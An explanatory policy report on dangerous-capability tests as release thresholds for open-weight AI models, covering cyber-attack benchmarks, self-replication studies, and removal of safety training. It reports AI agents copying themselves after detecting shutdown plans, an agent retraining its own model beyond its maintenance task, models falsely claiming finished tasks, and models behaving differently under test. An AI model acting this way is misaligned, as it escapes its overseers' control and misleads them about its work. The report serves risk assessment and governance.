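# Using Dangerous-Capability Test Results as Release Thresholds for Open-Weight AI Models

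## What a release threshold for open-weight models is

A release threshold is a stated test result at which a law, a technical standard or a company policy forbids, delays or attaches conditions to the publication of an AI model's weights. Weights are numbers, set during training, that a model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or one of Meta's Llama models, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Published weights can't be recalled, so a government that wants to keep a dangerous model out of general circulation has to act before publication, relying largely on tests.

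Most people instead use AI through hosted access, where the weights stay on the developer's computers and the user sends text in and gets text back. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can access to models published with their training data and code. The important step for a release threshold is the one from hosted access to publishing the weights. "Open-weight" implies less than "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, though someone who wants to repurpose a model mainly needs the weights.

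According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score the best public closed model had 93 days earlier. The lag in cyber capability is longer, at 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's index, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

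### Why publication is final

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases, one hosted and one open-weight. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which it published as open weights. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and no reliable method exists to stop them from using their copies or passing them on.

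Hosting sites can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users, but a determined user will find another copy. The developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

The provider of a hosted model can also watch for misuse, block requests with filters and close accounts. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, the provider can't see what they do with it, and they can switch off any filter that came with it. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo that. Licence terms are a weak substitute for these safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

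### What a wrong refusal costs

A threshold that blocks the release of a harmless model also does damage, often to people with the fewest alternatives. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and with East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Neither the broadcaster nor the farmers could have met these needs by renting access to a model.

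Open weights also help researchers. The release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier, and some of the work of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) requires access to weights. A hospital or law firm that runs the model itself can keep its data in-house, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. Open-weight models also compete on price. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, on tasks that both models solved every time, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A model that finds security flaws can also help defenders repair software, though attackers can use it just as well.

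### One test from start to finish

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, even if it wouldn't do so in ordinary use. Examples include helping to make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, and autonomous replication, in which an AI agent obtains computing resources, runs copies of itself on them and keeps them running without human help.

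AISI's test "The Last Ones" is a good example because the institute has published its main settings. The *task* is to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

A language model only produces text, so a test like this needs a *scaffold*, which is software that repeatedly passes the model's commands to the network and returns the results to the model. AISI stops each run at 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Each run is one *trial*, an independent attempt from the beginning, and each model normally gets ten. The model's *score* is the average number of steps it completes per run.

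In mid-2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It finished about level with Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. Each run cost an estimated $46, so ten would cost about $460, which is very little for evidence that a release might depend on.

### From harm to legal consequence

Suppose a regulator fears that criminals will use a published model to break into company networks on a large scale. The regulator names a capability that would make this harm more likely, such as carrying out a long network attack without human help, and picks a test for it, such as The Last Ones. The rule then sets a cut-off score, for instance an average of 20 out of 32 steps (the 20 is invented for this example), and requires a licence to publish any model that scores at or above it. The threshold therefore depends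 on a chain of harm, capability, test, score, cut-off and legal consequence, and a flaw at any link can make it fail.

Capability is an imperfect guide to harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) stress in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that harm also depends a good deal on how many people want to misuse the model, how able they are, and how well society has prepared. They observed that companies setting thresholds mostly asked whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was, which can make a threshold too strict.

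The test may also measure the capability poorly. AISI's simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a high score may overstate how well the model would do against a well-guarded company. A low score is ambiguous. A model that stalls at step 11 may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may be unable to follow a long plan, and AISI says its data cannot separate the two. A better scaffold might fix the planning problem.

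A model's score also depends partly on who tests it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing body, reports that its results on a well-known programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompt, scaffold and token budget. In mathematics, leaving out a prompt supplied by Z.ai lowered scores by 5–10%. A difference of that size could determine whether a model near a cut-off passes or fails.

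To justify a cut-off of 20 steps rather than 12, someone has to argue that the risk becomes unacceptable at about 20. Without at least a partial risk model, which is an account of the pathways that lead from a capability to harm, the cut-off is a guess. Koessler and colleagues consider a complete risk model extremely difficult to build for a technology with so many uses.

Even a well-chosen cut-off can trigger a response that doesn't work. Özcan and colleagues warn that when one company holds back a model as too dangerous, another can publish a similar one with minimal evaluation. A national law also does not bind a developer abroad. The response has to suit open weights, too. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly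 as good at hacking* (2026). The company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls. The delay gave defenders two more weeks, but anyone who downloads the weights can still try to remove any controls Z.ai built into them.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Lawmakers have so far mostly avoided this chain by using a simpler legal trigger called a compute threshold, which is based on the number of operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute-threshold regimes and finds that they all count the computing power used for training but leave out the computing power used to run a model afterwards.

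Training compute thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model yet to test, as Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*. The calculation takes little work, and a company that rents out the chips can verify it without learning any trade secrets. In their example, one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Reaching 10²⁵ operations takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips for ten weeks, and a purchase on that scale is hard to hide.

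Training compute is a crude measure of danger, as GLM-5.3 shows. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every gain comes from post-training, the further training that follows the first large run. Yet it more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on benchmarks for exploiting security flaws, and the company writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the first large run, which would give the two models exactly the same compute. The EU's method also counts later training, so it would show some difference, but a regulator could not tell from the number of extra operations that they had gone into hacking skill.

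Training-compute thresholds also miss the computation a model uses when it runs. In an illustration from *Beyond Training*, a capability needs 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's trigger, if it can reason at length and try repeatedly. People who download an open-weight model supply this extra computation after release, when the developer has already finished counting training operations. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this technique, called distillation, among the ways to get comparable capability with much less compute.

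Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They defend compute only as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, and say it should not generally determine which safety measures a model needs.

That closer look uses a capability threshold, which is defined by something the model can do. The release thresholds discussed here are of this kind. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI version might require that a release not raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider a risk threshold the ideal measure, but they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to use it on its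 own for now. They propose that companies and regulators first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to find the capability at which a model would exceed that risk, and rely mainly on the resulting capability threshold when making decisions.

### Showing that a capability is absent

One successful run proves that a model can do a task, but a failed run is much weaker evidence that it can't. The model may lack the ability, or it may have refused, run out of tokens, or had a poorly designed scaffold. It may also have failed by chance. An agent that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten runs in a row about 35% of the time. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities can go undetected before release.

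Permission to publish depends on showing that the capability is absent, which is harder than showing that it is present. Official tests do not yet show this. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained-in refusals in place and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound, since they measure only how far a user can get by prompting. AISI writes that it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and probably underestimated them slightly. These shortfalls are tolerable for comparing models, which was the main aim of both bodies, but they are a serious gap for a release decision. AISI ran its network attack ten times, but anyone with the weights can run it a hundred times for about $4,600, may improve the scaffold in the meantime, and needs only one run to succeed.

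Uncertainty about whether a model has a dangerous capability is also harder to handle when its weights will be public. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. This was workable because the companies kept control of the models. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so its developer has to show that the capability is missing even from a version deliberately retrained for harm. OpenAI attempted this before publishing its gpt-oss models by fine-tuning them adversarially, and reported that they still did not reach its "high" capability thresholds. How far that result can be trusted depends on how the testers' effort compares with that of the most patient and best-funded person who will download the weights.

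## Choosing the capability to test

Autonomous replication seems a natural trigger for a rule on open weights because it is as hard to undo as publication. Once an agent has copied itself across unsupervised machines, someone has to find and disable every copy. Yet the companies that first wrote replication into their safety policies have since demoted it, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic at first listed replication among the capabilities that called for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. In 2024 it made replication a checkpoint that did not by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026 it dropped replication from the list. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. Both companies mainly sell hosted access and can cut off an agent that runs on their servers, so a regulator of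 open weights may have reason to choose differently.

### RepliBench and the four parts of replication

AISI published a detailed test of replication, RepliBench, in 2025. Its designers adapted fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and work back through everything that has to happen first. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, arrived at four things an agent must be able to do:

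- obtain resources, meaning money or computing power for new copies
- copy its own weights out of the systems where its developer guards them
- install and run itself on new machines
- persist there, keeping its access and staying out of human control for long periods

These parts are covered by 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family, the agent signs up for an Amazon cloud account, including simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it must pass a "Know Your Customer" (KYC) check, the identity check that financial firms run on new clients, by producing a selfie and a matching fake ID. The family closest to the whole problem, "recursive replication", requires the agent to install a copy of itself across a network, and that copy to install another. All the tasks ran in a sealed environment, with outside services simulated where possible.

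Black and colleagues tested five leading models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when they counted only the hardest variants. The score was pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This measure is generous because a model that succeeds about once in 15 attempts scores 50%. The models handled cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments well. They struggled to set up lasting deployments from scratch and to get weights past realistic defences, and they failed the KYC check completely. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication.

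The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* web summary says that a model that can't do every part of replication probably can't replicate by the route the designers had in mind, but that a model that can do every part still might not manage the whole. The first inference is useful for a release rule, which needs evidence that a capability is absent. But some of the failures had little to do with ability. Models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, refused after noticing that the setting was simulated, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious. Someone who has the weights can try to train that behaviour away.

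The scores also went out of date quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were still weak at the later stages, running copies on new machines and persisting there. The institute still thought success in the real world unlikely, because an agent would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. Those models are now more than a year old, so the finding of no credible threat gives little reassurance about a model that a developer wants to publish today.

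### Why researchers at Fudan found the opposite

Some months before RepliBench appeared, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that open-weight models could already replicate. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. (The numbers before "B" are the models' sizes in billions of parameters, or weights.) They gave each model a command line and a scaffold that made it plan three steps ahead, started it in the folder that held its own code and weights, and told it to replicate itself on the local device. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten. Neither model ever refused. In one failed run, the agent shut down the server that ran its own model while trying to clear a suspected conflict.

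In their follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models and reported that 11 replicated themselves at least once in ten trials. Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 32B succeeded in 70% of trials, and Qwen2.5 14B, which fits on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30%. This time the copy had to run in a separate container, an isolated software environment that behaves like its own machine, and the researchers deliberately left out some necessary software. But they gave the agent the address of a service that hands out containers and the passkey to use it. The container had a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs AI models, and the agent's own folder held its weights and the scripts for starting them. A trial counted as a success if the copy answered a greeting.

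Pan and colleagues define self-replication as making a working copy "on a target device which it has access to". This definition covers one of RepliBench's four parts, running a copy on a new machine, and very little of the other three. Their agents did not have to steal weights from a guarded system, pay for a server, prove an identity or keep the copy running after the greeting. RepliBench was harder even on the shared part, because its agents had to build deployments from scratch.

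The Fudan team's complaint about earlier company tests is fair. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models could do only a few of the steps towards replication, but they published too little about their scaffolds for anyone to check whether a better one would have changed the result. They also asked their models to install a different, small model, whereas the Fudan agents had to copy the whole system they were part of.

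The two sets of findings are compatible. Several open-weight models from 2024 could install copies of themselves on a machine somebody else supplied, but none of the models tested in RepliBench could do everything needed to replicate without such help. A law that said "capable of self-replication" without specifying what the agent starts with would have let a regulator and a developer each cite a study in their favour.

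Shanghai AI Lab ran a different kind of test on open-weight models, described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It placed agents in a copy of a commercial computing environment that used Kubernetes, software for running many copies of a program across a group of machines. The lab recorded whether each agent could copy itself and whether it made more copies than the job needed. Larger models replicated more successfully, with rates of 70–80% for models of 70 and 405 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 72B made too many copies in every run and Qwen3 32B in 80% of them, while Llama models stopped at three or fewer copies. The lab placed AI agents overall in its "yellow zone", an early-warning band. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) also measured excessive copying, in more than 20 agents. Air and colleagues report that over half of the models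 tried to replicate when the researchers put them under operational pressure.

These tests measure a model's ability to copy itself together with its inclination to do so. Inclination is worth measuring in a hosted model, because users get the model as the developer trained it. It matters much less with open weights, since anyone can instruct or retrain a restrained Llama to make as many copies as it can. A release threshold should therefore not count restraint in a model's favor. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark of five tasks, is closer to what such a threshold needs, because it requires the copy to last and to work in different computing environments. Both open-weight and closed models had serious difficulties on it, including losing track of earlier information.

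### What the 2026 tests added

In work from the research group Palisade, Air and colleagues added the break-in. They gave an agent the address of a server running a web application with a single, easy security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, obtain login details, transfer the weights to the server, install the software and start a copy that answered queries. No human helped after the first prompt.

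| Model | Weights | Took full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | open | 36% | 0% (0 of 25) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | open | 64% | 19% (9 of 47) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | open | 81% | 13% (4 of 31) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open | 58% | 33% (16 of 48) |
| Claude Opus 4 | closed | 100% | 6% (2 of 36) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 100% | 16% (6 of 37) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 97% | 81% (29 of 36) |

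The rates leave out runs in which the model refused. The Claude models could not reach their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Their figures therefore measure skill at installing a model, and only the Qwen runs are strictly self-replication. For every model that completed the task, breaking into the server was easier than getting a copy running. Opus 4 took over the server every time but almost never got a copy running, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded four times out of five.

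In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, carrying its weights and the original prompt. The researchers had set up each target in advance and made sure the agent could reach it. None of the targets had the defences a real company would use, and they stored login details where a real web application rarely would.

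In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models can replicate end to end in simplified tests. GLM-5.2 took over all eight emulated Android devices on the test network in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to a Chinese news account, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). But it installed a much smaller model on them, Llama 3.1 8B. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the experiment did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere.

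That objection is sound if the small copies can't carry on by themselves. Pan and colleagues likewise left hosted models out of their tests because the original and all its "copies" stop together when the owner switches off the server. The researchers had also left the devices' debugging connection without a password or other authentication. They call the result an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", as Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*.

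Another of their results is relevant to the part of RepliBench that models struggled with in 2025. A model with only 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman say that models of up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if these models keep improving at their historical rate.

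### What changes when the weights are public

An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't have to steal its weights, because it can download them. In Air and colleagues' experiments, some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, without any suggestion from the researchers. The part of RepliBench that tests stealing weights is therefore irrelevant to an open-weight release, and a regulator who kept it in the score would underrate the danger. If a model scores 80% on each of the other three parts and zero on stealing weights, its average is 60%, but the relevant figure is 80%.

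Computing power then becomes the main constraint, and an agent can either pay for it or hack into other people's machines. Air and colleagues estimate that hardware able to run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1–2 an hour, so a copy that pays for its own hardware needs $24–48 a day. It may also have to pass identity checks, which stopped every model in RepliBench, though AISI expected better image generators to help models pass them soon.

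Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers with GPUs that an agent can both reach and exploit, but they did not test this. Zhou and Freeman's work suggests that GPUs may not always be necessary. They ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly 1,400 tokens (about a thousand words) an hour. They estimate that the number of replicators on such devices might take days to double.

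RepliBench was mainly about an agent that escapes and has to operate without human help. But anyone can download an open-weight model, give it a first machine, a bank account and a verified identity, and tell it to spread. An agent's failure to pass a know-your-customer (KYC) check is therefore little reassurance, because a person can pass the check for it.

The copies then multiply if each one produces more than one successor, on average, before somebody shuts it down. A copy that makes *n* attempts on suitable targets, each with probability *p* of success, leaves an average of *n* × *p* successors. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33%, four attempts are enough for growth. At 19% it takes six, and at 6% it takes 17. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so even 17 consecutive attempts would fit into a day. They cite a median of ten days for companies to detect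 an intrusion.

A given success rate in a test is therefore more alarming the more easy targets there are, and even a low rate is weak evidence of safety if they are plentiful. Air and colleagues measured *p* on easy targets, but *n* depends on the supply of vulnerable machines and on how fast defenders react. Governments can influence both the supply and the speed of reaction without restricting any release. The Chinese account of Zhou and Freeman's work mentions Britain's ban on weak default passwords in connected devices as one such measure.

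### The dispute over loss of control

"Loss of control" usually refers to an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes and that people can no longer stop. Deliberately launching a self-copying agent is misuse instead. Whether publishing weights makes loss of control more likely is in dispute.

In their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the developer Z.ai leave loss of control out of the risks they identify. They say there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes this risk worse than proprietary release does, and they promise to add the risk if such evidence appears. They still recognize loss of control as a risk, since the "red lines" they adopt from an earlier framework include it.

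Their position has some merit. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously by the time of its trends report. The experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using AI agents than about AI acting on its own. Air and colleagues take rogue agents seriously but acknowledge that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate. Most of the strongest models are also closed, and more capable systems are presumably harder to contain.

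However, publication means a rogue agent doesn't have to steal or recreate its model's weights before it can run independently. Published weights could also help an agent built on a closed model. In Air and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.6 could not copy itself but was very good at installing Qwen, and a rogue agent might use an open-weight model like that as a substitute.

Publishing a model's weights also means that no central party can stop an agent that runs on them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, or self-spreading program, that runs open-weight models on the computers it has broken into. It spread across a test network of Linux, Windows and smart devices. No AI company could have stopped it by refusing requests or limiting use, because it used no company's service. People launched this worm, so it counts as misuse, but the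 maker of such a worm might also be unable to stop it, which brings the case close to loss of control.

The most direct evidence comes from *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), by the security company Irregular. A coding agent received a routine maintenance job on an application that ran on an open-weight model. The agent retrained and replaced the model, although nobody had told it to train anything. Future instances of the agent would also run on that model, so the agent had altered its own successors. Irregular showed that this kind of training can remove learned refusals. An agent that can only send requests to a hosted model cannot alter the model's weights. Pan and colleagues had earlier reported cases in which an open-weight agent, while working on an unrelated task, found signs that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without explicit instructions.

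This evidence all comes from controlled experiments, which show what can happen but don't measure how much open release adds to the risk. Tse and colleagues can therefore still say that the comparison they ask for is missing. Their plan to wait for it is harder to defend, because the models it concerns will already be public by the time it is available. Both sides also have commercial interests. Z.ai publishes its weights, and Anthropic, whose researchers issued the October warning, sells access to closed models.

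Misuse alone can justify testing for replication, so someone drafting a threshold doesn't have to settle the dispute. Tse and colleagues accept that open weights increase the risk of misuse. A criminal's worm and a rogue agent need much the same abilities, and a capability test gives the same result whoever starts the agent.

### Cyber, biology and AI research as alternatives

Whether replication causes harm depends on what the copies do. AISI's summary of RepliBench lists possible consequences ranging from a persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks. A regulator should compare replication with other capabilities by how many further steps lie between a high test score and actual damage.

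Few steps separate passing a cyber test from causing real harm. An agent that breaks into a simulated network carries out much the same actions as one that breaks into a real network, except that the real network may have active defenders. The user needs a motive and a target but little skill. Cyber scores also still differ between models. AISI found that models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and saw the first success on an expert-level task in 2025. Cyber capability has already led Z.ai to hold back an open-weight release, GLM-5.3. However, a strict threshold would also keep useful tools from defenders.

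Biological tests measure the harm less directly, though the worst outcome could be far more severe. The cheapest tests use written questions. AISI's biology set has more than 280, on which experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%. Leading models passed that score in 2024, so exceeding it no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from an ordinary one. Studies with human participants are more informative. In one, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). As a hypothetical example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would correspond to about 54% with AI. Anyone with feasible instructions would still have to obtain the materials and do the laboratory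 work. Such studies also need many volunteers and take time, so they are hard to repeat for every release.

The ability to do AI research would cause harm least directly. The fear is that AI will speed up AI development beyond what people can manage, so the damage would come through later systems that the published model helped to build. Tests of this ability rely heavily on general programming skill. The models AISI tested completed hour-long software tasks less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025, and the same improvement makes a model useful to ordinary programmers. A release threshold on this capability would tend to block the best open-weight models, even though nobody can yet link a particular score to the harm. A high score makes more sense as a reason to test a model more closely than as a reason to withhold it.

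Replication falls between cyber and biology, and it overlaps with cyber. Most of the models Air and colleagues tested broke into systems more easily than they produced a working copy, so a well-chosen cyber threshold would probably catch such models before a replication threshold did. But a cyber threshold would miss an agent that rents computers with earned or donated money, and it would not show whether an attack could keep growing after its author was no longer involved.

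A drafter could therefore make cyber capability the main trigger and use a replication test to decide how strict the response should be. The replication test should start with the weights and one machine, which any downloader already has. The agent should then have to find or pay for another machine on its own and leave a copy of itself there that can do the same.

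## Testing the model as others could modify it

Someone who wants to launch a self-copying agent can train an open-weight model further, so that it stops refusing or gets better at the task. A release test therefore has to cover the models that other people could make from the weights as well as the published version, which is often the least dangerous.

One of OpenAI's biology tests shows how much further training can change a model's score. The test consists of long written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, and human experts score about 20% on it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. A regulator who tested only the published version would have recorded that score, but the model beat the experts after OpenAI's researchers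 trained it further.

Refusals can also stop a test from measuring capability. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on the closed Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. The open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks. On tasks like those, a tester has no refusals to remove from GLM-5.2 but still doesn't know what further training could add.

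Many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But they can download a version that somebody else has modified. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* reports that about 7,000 open-weight models have had their safeguards deliberately removed. A pilot test described in *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, found almost no guardrails left on models of this kind. The skill of the most capable person willing to share a modified model therefore matters much more than the skill of the average user.

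Developers can also weaken safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may publish a less guarded version.

### Four levels of modification

A tester has to decide how far to go. The options form a rough scale.

| Level | What the tester does | Who could do the same | Cost of the modification |
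|---|---|---|---|
| As released | Prompts the model | Anyone | None |
| Refusals removed | Trains the model lightly or edits its weights | A developer with public tools | From tens of dollars |
| Trained on dangerous material | Trains the model at length on specialist data | A team with machine-learning and subject expertise | Up to millions of dollars |
| Trained as an agent | Lets the model practise long tasks with tools and rewards success | A team that can also build realistic practice environments | Up to millions of dollars |

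Prompting alone can include "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around refusals, which ordinary users can copy from the internet. Tse and colleagues distinguish these users from skilled developers, who work on a single server with public tools, and from professional teams, who can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. The most capable group has money, data and expertise comparable to those of the model's original developer.

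Removing a model's refusals is cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack with thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The largest models need more hardware. Software that the research organisation FAR.AI built to test such attacks handles models of up to roughly 300 billion parameters on one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which a small company or a determined individual could rent.

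The two higher levels cost more because the modifier needs chips and either good data or tasks that a computer can grade automatically. For its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but who could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The budget limit alone would hardly prevent that, because the larger model's training run took 2.1 million H100-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At an illustrative $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The assumption must therefore rest mainly on expertise, data and the cost of failed attempts.

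### What removing refusals reveals

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much dangerous capability a model's refusals hide. They used FAR.AI's toolkit to test models before and after removing their safeguards, and they call the difference in results the safety gap. They studied five Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion.

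Their measure, "effective dangerous capability", is accuracy multiplied by compliance. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. These questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of 283 openly harmful biology questions that the model answers instead of refusing. The researchers combined two tests because they knew of no benchmark that pairs realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one could be a security risk.

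In the Llama family, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful questions, while modified versions complied with up to 95%. If compliance went from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and largest models, the product of accuracy and compliance would rise by about 0.50 for the smallest (from 0.03 to 0.52) and 0.77 for the largest (from 0.04 to 0.81).

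The original models' scores of 0.03 and 0.04 matter as much for a release rule as the gap. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, because the larger ones knew more but also refused more reliably. A cut-off applied to the published versions would have treated a 1-billion-parameter model and a 405-billion-parameter model as about equally safe. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which complied more often than related models even before modification.

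The measure is too crude to serve as a legal cut-off. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so a model that knew nothing and complied 95% of the time would still score about 0.24 by guessing. Accuracy and compliance are also measured on different questions, and a model that answers harmless questions well may do worse on dangerous ones. Both model families date from 2024 and had fairly simple safeguards. The finding that the gap grows with size is more useful than any particular score, though it rests on only two families.

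The removal method can also affect test results. Fine-tuning typically lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. A method that needs no training caused almost no loss. A tester who uses a clumsy method may damage the model and then mistake the damage for a lack of ability.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Removing a model's refusals shows what it can already do. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI also tried to make it more capable in biology and cybersecurity. In this method, called adversarial fine-tuning, testers train a model further to find out what a malicious user could make it do. OpenAI mostly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward.

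They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it public and in-house specialist data. Early experiments showed that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, so they added training material for that skill.

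For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a small, deliberately vulnerable system. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also tested the model on five simulated networks, where it had to chain many steps.

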